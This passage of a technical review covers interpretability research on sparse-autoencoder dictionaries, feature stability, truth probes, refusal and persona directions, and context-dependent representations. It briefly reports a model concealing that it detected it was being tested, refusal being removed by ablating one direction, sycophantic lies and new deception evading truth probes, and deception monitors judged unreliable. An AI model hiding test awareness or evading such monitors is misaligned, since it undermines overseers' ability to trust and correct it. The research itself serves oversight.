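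In Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of 32,768 atoms had a match. In Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,072 atoms did. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of one dictionary's atoms appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many of the unmatched atoms still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could usually identify which passages activated the atom. A single training run therefore misses some features that a researcher would want to know about.

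Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. They called an atom stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They compared decoder directions only, with the same limit of 0.7. The results depended heavily on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity:

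| Method | Active atoms | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keep the 64 largest strengths | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| A learned threshold for each atom | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The penalty gives the most reproducible dictionary but a worse fit. More training helps only up to a point. With the method that keeps the 64 largest strengths, the share of unstable atoms levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

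The unstable atoms also had less influence. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described spelling or punctuation. Removing stable atoms damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Individual unstable atoms rarely reappeared, but together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often find the same region but divide it up differently. To test whether this could happen even when a true dictionary exists, they built artificial activations from a fixed list of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an atom for one of the other 20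 had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

The spark condition from the uniqueness theorems explains why the 20 were hard to recover. Any three directions in a plane can cancel to zero, so the condition fails and the theorems don't guarantee a unique answer. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that unstable atoms in real models may not all have this cause.

### Why failure to find a unique dictionary does not rule one out

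The artificial test was built to have a global dictionary, yet different runs produced different dictionaries. Two dictionaries that both fit the activations are evidence against uniqueness, but they also show that such a dictionary exists.

Training can also fail to find the dictionary even when only one exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. Cui and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can also find the right directions but give them the wrong strengths when several interfering features are active. Runs may therefore disagree because of the autoencoder or its training, because the activations are ambiguous, or for both reasons.

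Combining runs can remove part of the disagreement between them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled atoms from many autoencoders, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and depended much less on any single seed. But a dictionary can be more reproducible without being the one the network uses.

A good score on other tests does not guarantee reproducible features either, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* (2026).

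### Different sizes

Dictionaries of unequal size differ more systematically. In *feature splitting*, one atom in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower atoms in a larger one. For example, a small dictionary had one atom for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three separate atoms for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

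If splitting were the only difference, a large dictionary would be a more detailed version of a small one. Leask and colleagues tested this by *stitching*, or moving atoms from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding an atom reduces the error, the atom contains information that the small dictionary lacked. If it increases the error, the atom overlaps with atoms already in the small dictionary and should replace them.

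Of the 1,536 atoms in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 atoms of the next smaller one. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such atoms to the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

Some of the overlapping atoms resembled several atoms in the smaller dictionary, which splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square, or it can have nine atoms, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the dictionary of nine, even though it contains no new information.

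To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a *meta-autoencoder* to rewrite each of another autoencoder's 49,152 atom directions as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. An atom for Albert Einstein split into entries that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. The entries accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. Given descriptions of an atom's entries, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

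Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, though they are unsure whether such a list exists. Their result is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which apply only to comparisons between dictionaries with the same number of atoms M and the same limit K on active atoms. The six-atom dictionary has K = 2 and the nine-atom one has K = 1. Each could be the only dictionary possible for its values of M and K, and the theorems would still not settle which one contains the "real" features.

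### Feature absorption

An atom can also be inactive on some inputs that have its feature. David Chanin and colleagues described this as *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose a dictionary has one atom for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but if the "lion" atom includes the "starts with L" direction, only that atom needs to be active. The general atom is then active on "lemon" and "ladder" but not on "lion". The penalty on total strength favours this, just as it favoured the combined atoms for sports and court reports, and the reconstruction remains perfect.

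Absorption can make a dictionary inadequate even when its existence is not in doubt. The label "starts with L" looks right on most examples, and the reconstruction error does not reveal the exception. A deception monitor could have a similar gap if a more specific atom, such as one for tax fraud, absorbed the general deception atom. However, Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their autoencoders and doubt that it is the main cause of the differences between seeds. The available test may not suit the layers they studied.

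### Features that are not single directions

Some features need more than one direction. Engels and four colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months. Moving around the circle corresponds to counting forwards in time. When they changed the position on the circle in two models, the models' answers to questions such as "What is two days after Monday?" changed accordingly.

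A dictionary can describe a circle with several atoms, but the model uses the angle, which no single atom represents. As with the Bloch Walk's disc, more than one set of atoms may fit equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Usha Bhalla and colleagues argue that dictionaries for such concepts should be expected to vary with the seed. To describe these concepts adequately, a researcher may have to interpret groups of atoms instead of single ones.

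### Weak results on practical tasks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe detected harmful requests better than detectors built from an autoencoder's dictionary atoms, including on unfamiliar types of request. A linear probe is a single direction trained on labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets. They found no consistent advantage for dictionaries, even with few examples or unreliable labels, where a dictionary might be expected to help. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that simpler methods also steered a model's output better than autoencoders did.

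By December 2025, the DeepMind team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

These results are evidence that the dictionaries researchers have trained are inadequate, but they are weaker evidence about dictionaries in general. A probe learns from labels for the exact task, while an autoencoder learns without labels, so a dictionary can contain the right information and still perform worse than the probe because it spreads a concept over many atoms.

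Progress since then has been hard to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, and that the others are noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than the field had assumed. Small improvements on these tests are therefore weak evidence that dictionaries have become more adequate.

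An atom can also have a readable label without reflecting anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the atoms could still receive labels that scored well on automated tests. But stable atoms largely disappeared, which suggests that the stable atoms in the trained model reflect something it learned.

### Features shared across languages and models

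The evidence for a global dictionary comes mostly from atoms that keep their meaning in very different inputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet. One atom responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Another responded to backdoors in computer code and to pictures of hidden cameras.

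In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers found a similar pattern when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same features across the three languages to represent smallness and the request for an opposite, and separate features to determine the language of the answer. Suppressing or replacing the shared features changed the answer in the expected way, which is better evidence of adequacy than a label alone. But these examples were selected, so they do not show how many features behave this way.

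Dictionaries can also still work after the model is trained further. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues took autoencoders trained on base models, which continue a text, and applied them to the chat models made from them. They reported that this worked well for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B. Shone and Dunlap found similar evidence for neurons in a case study. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base version, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

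Different models may develop similar representations too. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, even if one learns from text and another from images. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić disputed this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They showed that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even without real agreement. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling the items.

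After the correction, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, if one model places "violin" close to "cello", another tends to do so as well. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

This dispute is about whether two models share one geometry. Either model could have or lack a global dictionary whether or not their geometries match. But if the geometries match only within neighbourhoods, researchers can't assume that one linear map will translate every feature of one model into a feature of the other.

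### Features of the activations or of the model

Lucius Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai raised a deeper objection in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). An autoencoder is trained to find patterns that help reconstruct activations. Those patterns depend partly on the data and need not be the units the network uses. Bushnaq and Chughtai therefore distinguish features of the activations from features of the model.

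Suppose blue squares are common in the training data, but later layers read colour and shape separately. An atom for "blue square" would help to reconstruct the activations, although no step in the network uses the combination as a unit. A network can also pass on patterns in its input that it never uses. The readable labels from the random GPT-2 are consistent with this, since that network had not learned to use anything.

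If the objection is right, bigger autoencoders would not help, because the missing information is in how the network transforms its activations.

One alternative is to decompose the network's parameters, the fixed numbers that determine its computations. Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It writes the parameters θ as a sum of components:

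θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component should be simple, and each input should need as few components as possible, so that removing the others hardly changes the output. In tests on toy networks, the method recovered mechanisms that the researchers already knew. Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced a version that is easier to scale in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). This version breaks each weight matrix into very simple pieces and removes random amounts of the pieces that an input seems not to need.

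A network's parameters are the same in every context, so a parameter decomposition is global by construction, and the context determines only which components matter. But as with dictionaries, a useful decomposition must limit the number and complexity of its components, because otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Another alternative is to go back to neurons. The output of a layer of neurons is a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, each multiplied by how active the neuron is. These directions are a dictionary that comes with the network. It reconstructs the layer's output without error and does not depend on an autoencoder's random seed, but it may not be sparse or understandable.

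In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons expanding from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

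Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on his threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study also from Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the claim little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both sides could be partly right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to and still know little about how billions of connections produce an answer.

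Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks, without training a dictionary. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. This is evidence that neurons are useful, but not that each one has the same meaning everywhere.

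### From atoms to text

In his update of December 2026, Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from complete decompositions. He writes that a full account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, and that translating activations into text is proving more tractable. He also gives reasons unrelated to whether a global dictionary exists. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. The team also has to investigate real incidents, such as attacks by Claude on other people's computer systems. It therefore favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months.

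*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-documented tool for translating activations into words. The tool uses two copies of the language model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

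Like a sparse autoencoder, this tool compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but it uses ordinary language instead of a list of atoms. Researchers do not have to fix the number of concepts in advance or label them afterwards. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped researchers find cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention it. They supported these findings with independent methods.

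The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and the second copy could learn to interpret a phrase in an unusual way. A description that sounds right may therefore be wrong, just as a plausible label on an atom may be. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

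Other work at Anthropic still looks for one readout that works in every context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads the concepts in an activation with a linear map. They grouped each layer's activations into clusters, fitted a separate map to each cluster, and combined the maps into one using learned weights, which mostly served to discard clusters with poor readouts. The combined map revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, which averaged over all positions equally. A single linear map can therefore be useful across many contexts, although the improvement came from leaving out some of the clusters' maps.

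## Do features change their meaning with context?

An atom can help to reconstruct activations in every context and still mean different things in them. Researchers who report such a change may have observed any of three things, each with its own test:

| What changes | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | an atom for "injury" responds to injuries in sports reports but misses them in court reports | choose texts with the property from both contexts and compare how often the atom is active |
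| Location | the network stores "injury" along one direction in sports reports and along another in court reports | train a linear probe in one context and apply it in the other |
| Effect | strengthening one direction makes the model write about injuries in sports reports and appeals in court reports | add the same vector to the activations in both contexts and compare the outputs |

Whether a dictionary atom is active already depends on context, so a change in its activity counts against the dictionary only if the atom fails to activate when its property is present. If context changes where a property is represented, the dictionary needs extra atoms. If context changes an atom's effect, the atom's label has to depend on context too.

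A difference between contexts in any of these tests is what physicists call signalling, so it shows context-sensitivity, not contextuality. How serious a problem it is for a global dictionary depends on how large a context label would be needed to account for the change.

### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset used to interpret it. The researchers tried to interpret neurons in BERT's last layer by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

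Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which there was no particular reason to expect the network to use.

The main explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, and these neighbours differ between datasets.

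Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways to represent a concept. A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common everywhere. A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction only in the region of one kind of text. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction.

To look for global concepts, they sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In each dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The frequency rose steadily in all four datasets, or fell steadily in all four, for only 1.6% of pairs. That is still far more than the roughly 0.06% expected if the four datasets were unrelated, so some global directions exist.

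The illusion shows that a researcher can't reliably label a direction from the top examples in one dataset. It isn't evidence that the network gave neuron 221 three meanings, because random directions produce the same illusion.

### The polytope lens

In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture proposed the polytope lens, which gives a theoretical reason to expect a feature's effect to change with context. In a network with ReLUs, each neuron in the later layers is either on or off, depending on the activation. The boundaries between on and off divide activation space into regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the later layers act as a single linear map plus a constant, so a step in a given direction always has the same effect there, but it can have a different effect in another polytope.

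For example, suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If x₂ is 1, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1. If x₂ is 0, the same change leaves the output at 0.

The list of active neurons identifies the polytope. A researcher can compute this list from the activation and use it as a context label, and a feature's effect does not change within a polytope. However, the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the label is practical only if many polytopes can share a dictionary entry. This is plausible because neighbouring polytopes usually differ in a single neuron, and the network behaves almost the same way in each.

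Black and colleagues found that most clusters of nearby activations in GPT-2 and in an image classifier had a single meaning. They also used an older method related to dictionary learning to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 Small, and these appeared to be largely monosemantic. They concluded that some feature directions are coherent across all the polytopes of a layer.

### Words with several senses

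Ambiguous words are a direct test of whether a dictionary handles changes of activity correctly. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and two different senses in the other half, as "space" does in sentences about astronauts and about the gap between someone's teeth. With a good dictionary, the word's strongest atom should be the same in both sentences if the sense is the same, and different if the sense differs.

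In GPT-2 Small, the strongest atom for "space" in the astronaut sense favoured words such as "flight" and "gravity", while the strongest atom for "space" meaning a gap favoured "occupied" and "vacated". Accuracy improved with dictionary size up to about 49,000 atoms and then levelled off. Autoencoders with an ordinary ReLU and a penalty on total strength had the best overall score, ahead of two newer types designed for lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Different senses were more likely to have different atoms from about the sixth of the model's twelve layers onwards, although reconstruction was worse in those layers.

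Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest atom does not always reflect the word's sense. Choosing atoms at random would also separate different senses almost perfectly, so a high score for separation means little unless the dictionary also gives matching senses the same atom. By default, the autoencoders were trained on text from the same collection as the test sentences, which may have made the task easier.

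When the test succeeds, it supports a global dictionary, because each sense has its own atom.

### Does truth have one direction?

Truth is a harder case, and it matters more to an auditor who wants to detect lies. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones and carry over to other datasets. Later researchers measured how far this holds. Most use a score called AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

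Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest statements were of the form "The city of Paris is in France." Others were negated, combined two facts, counted cities or did arithmetic. Some of the results were:

| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| simple city facts, layers 4 to 10 | negated city facts | about 0 |
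| one-step arithmetic, layer 25 | city facts, including negated and combined ones | 0.96 |
| counting among two cities, layer 25 | counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| counting among five cities, layer 25 | counting among five cities | 0.82 |

The direction could score 0 without changing its meaning if it tracked whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and France do, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. The direction would then mean the same thing in both sentences, and "truth" would be the wrong label for it. In the middle layers, a direction that works for both kinds of sentence takes over.

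Putting "Is the following correct?" before a city fact also changed the best direction for truth, making it almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. But different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so a label with two values, "asked to judge" and "not asked", might account for most of this change. The counting results are harder to explain with such a label because the activations for true and false statements were increasingly mixed together. The model may not have computed the answer, or it may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

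Other groups found a similar pattern. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe still works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Poulis and colleagues describe its results as strong for simple logical changes to statements and weaker for general question-answering datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred between factual-recall tasks but generally failed on other tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper presents as evidence that different tasks use separate subspaces.

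However, a large angle between two probes does not establish a change of location. Suppose activations vary along the first coordinate but never along the second. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) then give identical rankings, even though their cosine is −0.8. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, avoid this problem by weighting the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

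cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

In the example, this gives 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, an activation has 8,192 entries, but the data varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for any one kind worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, and about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The second score is harder to interpret because the researchers counted true statements as lies if the user expected false ones, so a direction that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 instead of 1.

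A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them, so a common direction did exist despite the failure to carry over. When the researchers removed the general directions from the activations, they also found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. The network therefore contains general directions, domain-specific directions, and some that work in several domains but not all.

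This is good evidence for a truth readout that works across the tested domains, but it does not show that the network uses that readout. A joint probe could be a sum of directions that each matter in only one domain. In a steering test on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The average changes in log-probability were only +0.05 and −0.07, and factual questions may favour directions learned from facts. Ying and colleagues warn that a new type of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

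A direction can also show signs of being partly stable despite a low score. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that use only the wording. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the wording classifier got 0% right on statements that one is smaller. The probe for Llama 2 13B got 7% right and the one for the 70B model got 55%. The larger model's score is close to chance but far above what would be expected from the wording alone.

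### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The most striking changes occur within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and trained a probe to separate the factual answers from the false ones. They then repeated the questions after various conversations and calculated a margin:

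margin = Σ (probe score of the correct answer − probe score of the wrong answer)

A negative margin means that the probe now ranks the answers backwards.

A short exchange in which the user announced "opposite day" was enough to reverse it. The probe might simply have tracked the answer the model was likely to give, so the researchers trained a new probe on questions with and without the exchange. Its direction had to work in both cases.

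They then replayed two longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the new probe still worked. On questions about the topic of the conversation, its margin became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

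| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The 12B version of Gemma showed reversals similar to those in the 27B version, but the 4B version changed little.

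Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not a change in the model's stored information. If they are right, the direction might keep a fixed meaning under a different label, such as "true according to the current role". That label would fit both the reversal on chakras and the stability on general facts. But an auditor who used the direction to detect falsehoods would still miss those that counted as true in the model's current role.

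A steering experiment provides clearer evidence that a direction's effect can change with context. The researchers found a direction that, with no earlier conversation, made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made the model more likely to answer no. After the consciousness conversation, it made yes more likely again. The researchers took this direction from the token before the answer, so the experiment does not show what the directions for factual answers do.

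A context label with two values could account for this reversal by recording whether the direction currently favours yes or no. But researchers could not have predicted the label's value for the chakras conversation from the results obtained without a conversation, or from those for the other topic. The label can help predict a reversal only if researchers can read its value from the activation, for example by identifying the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this, and they studied only a few conversations.

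### Directions that work across many prompts

Some directions have much more dependable effects across many different requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues took 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and, for each, subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

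In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions control refusal, not just one, and that some are largely independent of one another. An auditor who monitored only one might miss a change in the others.

Character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up also have usable directions, as Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues found in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The reading along a trait's direction just before a model answered predicted how strongly the answer would show that trait, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.83. Such directions might supply the missing label for the model's role. But the correlations came mostly from differences between types of prompt and were weaker among prompts of the same type.

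A steering direction can work well on average while its effect on an individual prompt remains uncertain. Daniel Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering directions for dozens of behaviours in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). The effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, and for some behaviours steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of prompts.

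### Dictionaries that take the preceding text into account

Most sparse autoencoders treat each token's activation as a separate example. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that this amounts to a false assumption about language. The usual sparsity penalty is a sum over tokens. Minimising it is like assuming that the atoms' strengths at each position are statistically independent of those at other positions, and that every position needs about the same number of atoms.

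Real activations fit neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that the effective number of dimensions in the activations grew as a text went on, and that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. The penalty doesn't prevent an ordinary autoencoder from learning features that last for many tokens, but training doesn't reward such features either, and the autoencoder may split a smooth change in the activations among many unrelated atoms.

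Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that the earlier text predicts and a part that is new:

x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

The matrix D contains the atoms. An attention layer computes the predictable strengths p_t from earlier activations, using the current one to decide which of them matter. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes the new strengths n_t from whatever remains. Training minimises

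‖x_t − D(p_t + n_t)‖² + λR(n_t)

where R is a sparsity penalty that applies only to the new part.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as the best ordinary autoencoder. Its normalised error was lower on stories (0.139 against 0.152), the same on web text and slightly higher on code (0.152 against 0.149). The predictable part can use any number of atoms at once, so this result is not a gain in sparsity.

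The strengths reveal more about the text as a whole. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens came from the same event in a story. These parts also reflected the correct structure of misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb.

In another test, the model read a random walk through an invented network of ordinary words, such as "apple" and "car". Only the text determined which words were neighbours. A two-dimensional plot of the predictable part recovered the layout of the network. When the researchers replaced the final token's representation with that of another word, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of nine words. None of the other methods allowed this kind of edit.

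Both parts use the same list of atoms, so the method keeps one global set of directions, while the preceding text influences their strengths. Sharing atoms does not show that they keep their meanings across contexts. Lubana and colleagues labelled individual atoms only for the new part. They interpreted the predictable part by comparing whole patterns of strengths.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) make a smaller change in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that the subject of a passage stays roughly constant from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice vary quickly, so they reserve 20% of the atoms for slowly changing, high-level features and leave the other 80% for the rest. The high-level atoms first reconstruct as much of the activation as they can alone, and the full set then fills in what they miss.

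An extra term in the training objective keeps the high-level atoms steady. If z_t is the list of their strengths at token t, and s is the cosine between two such lists, the main part of the term is

−log [ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}^{(j)}) ]

The sum runs over the preceding tokens of all the passages in a training batch, including the current token's own predecessor. The term is small when the token resembles that predecessor more than it resembles tokens from other passages. This comparison prevents the atoms from becoming steady by having the same strengths everywhere.

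With 16,000 atoms on Gemma 2 2B, this autoencoder explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two standard types. Its high-level atoms changed more slowly from token to token, and a probe identified a passage's subject more accurately from them. In steering tests with 30 features, the high-level atoms changed the content of the text while keeping it more coherent than the standard atoms did. Steering with the standard atoms often made the model repeat single words.

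The training term caused part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced it with a simple penalty on change between neighbouring tokens, a probe's accuracy on Pythia 160M fell by 7 percentage points at identifying the subject and by 10 at identifying the passage a token came from. When they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one, accuracy at identifying the passage rose by 11 points, but accuracy on grammar fell by 10. The features therefore depend on what the researchers choose to hold constant.

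An atom that is steady within a passage may still change meaning between contexts. It could mean one thing throughout a conversation about chakras and another throughout a science quiz without increasing the training term, because the term rewards similarity only between tokens of the same passage. To train directly for a stable meaning, researchers would need pairs of texts from different contexts that share a property, and would have to train the same atom to respond to both.

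## Can a failure to combine local descriptions be measured inside a network?

If a direction changes its meaning between contexts, researchers could describe each context separately and then measure the mismatch between the descriptions. Several papers from 2026 attempt this with tools from geometry and sheaf theory. They compare neighbouring regions of one layer, inputs along a closed path, or paraphrases of the same sentence. Most of their mismatch measurements are above zero, but a layer with a perfect global dictionary can produce values above zero too.

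### Javidnia's atlas

Javidnia built his atlas for layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, using about 200,000 activations on encyclopedia articles, web pages and code. The construction has four steps:

1. Sort the activations into 128 clusters of nearby points. Each cluster is a *chart*, a region with its own local description.
2. In each cluster u, find the 32 perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most. If these axes are the columns of a matrix B_u, an activation x has the local coordinates B_uᵀx.
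3. Link each cluster to the clusters with the nearest centres. The overlap of two linked clusters u and v consists of the activations whose two nearest centres are those of u and v.
4. If an overlap contains at least 256 activations, fit the matrix T that best predicts v's coordinates from u's. Then find Q, the rotation closest to T (reflections count as rotations here).

Some links have too little overlap. The largest connected group contains 90 clusters and 173 links. Javidnia looks for three obstructions to a global description, which he calls shearing, holonomy and jamming.

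*Shearing* compares Q with a second translation, P, which ignores the activations in the overlap and uses only the axes. P is the rotation closest to B_vᵀB_u. With k = 32 coordinates, the shearing of a link is

D_shear = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

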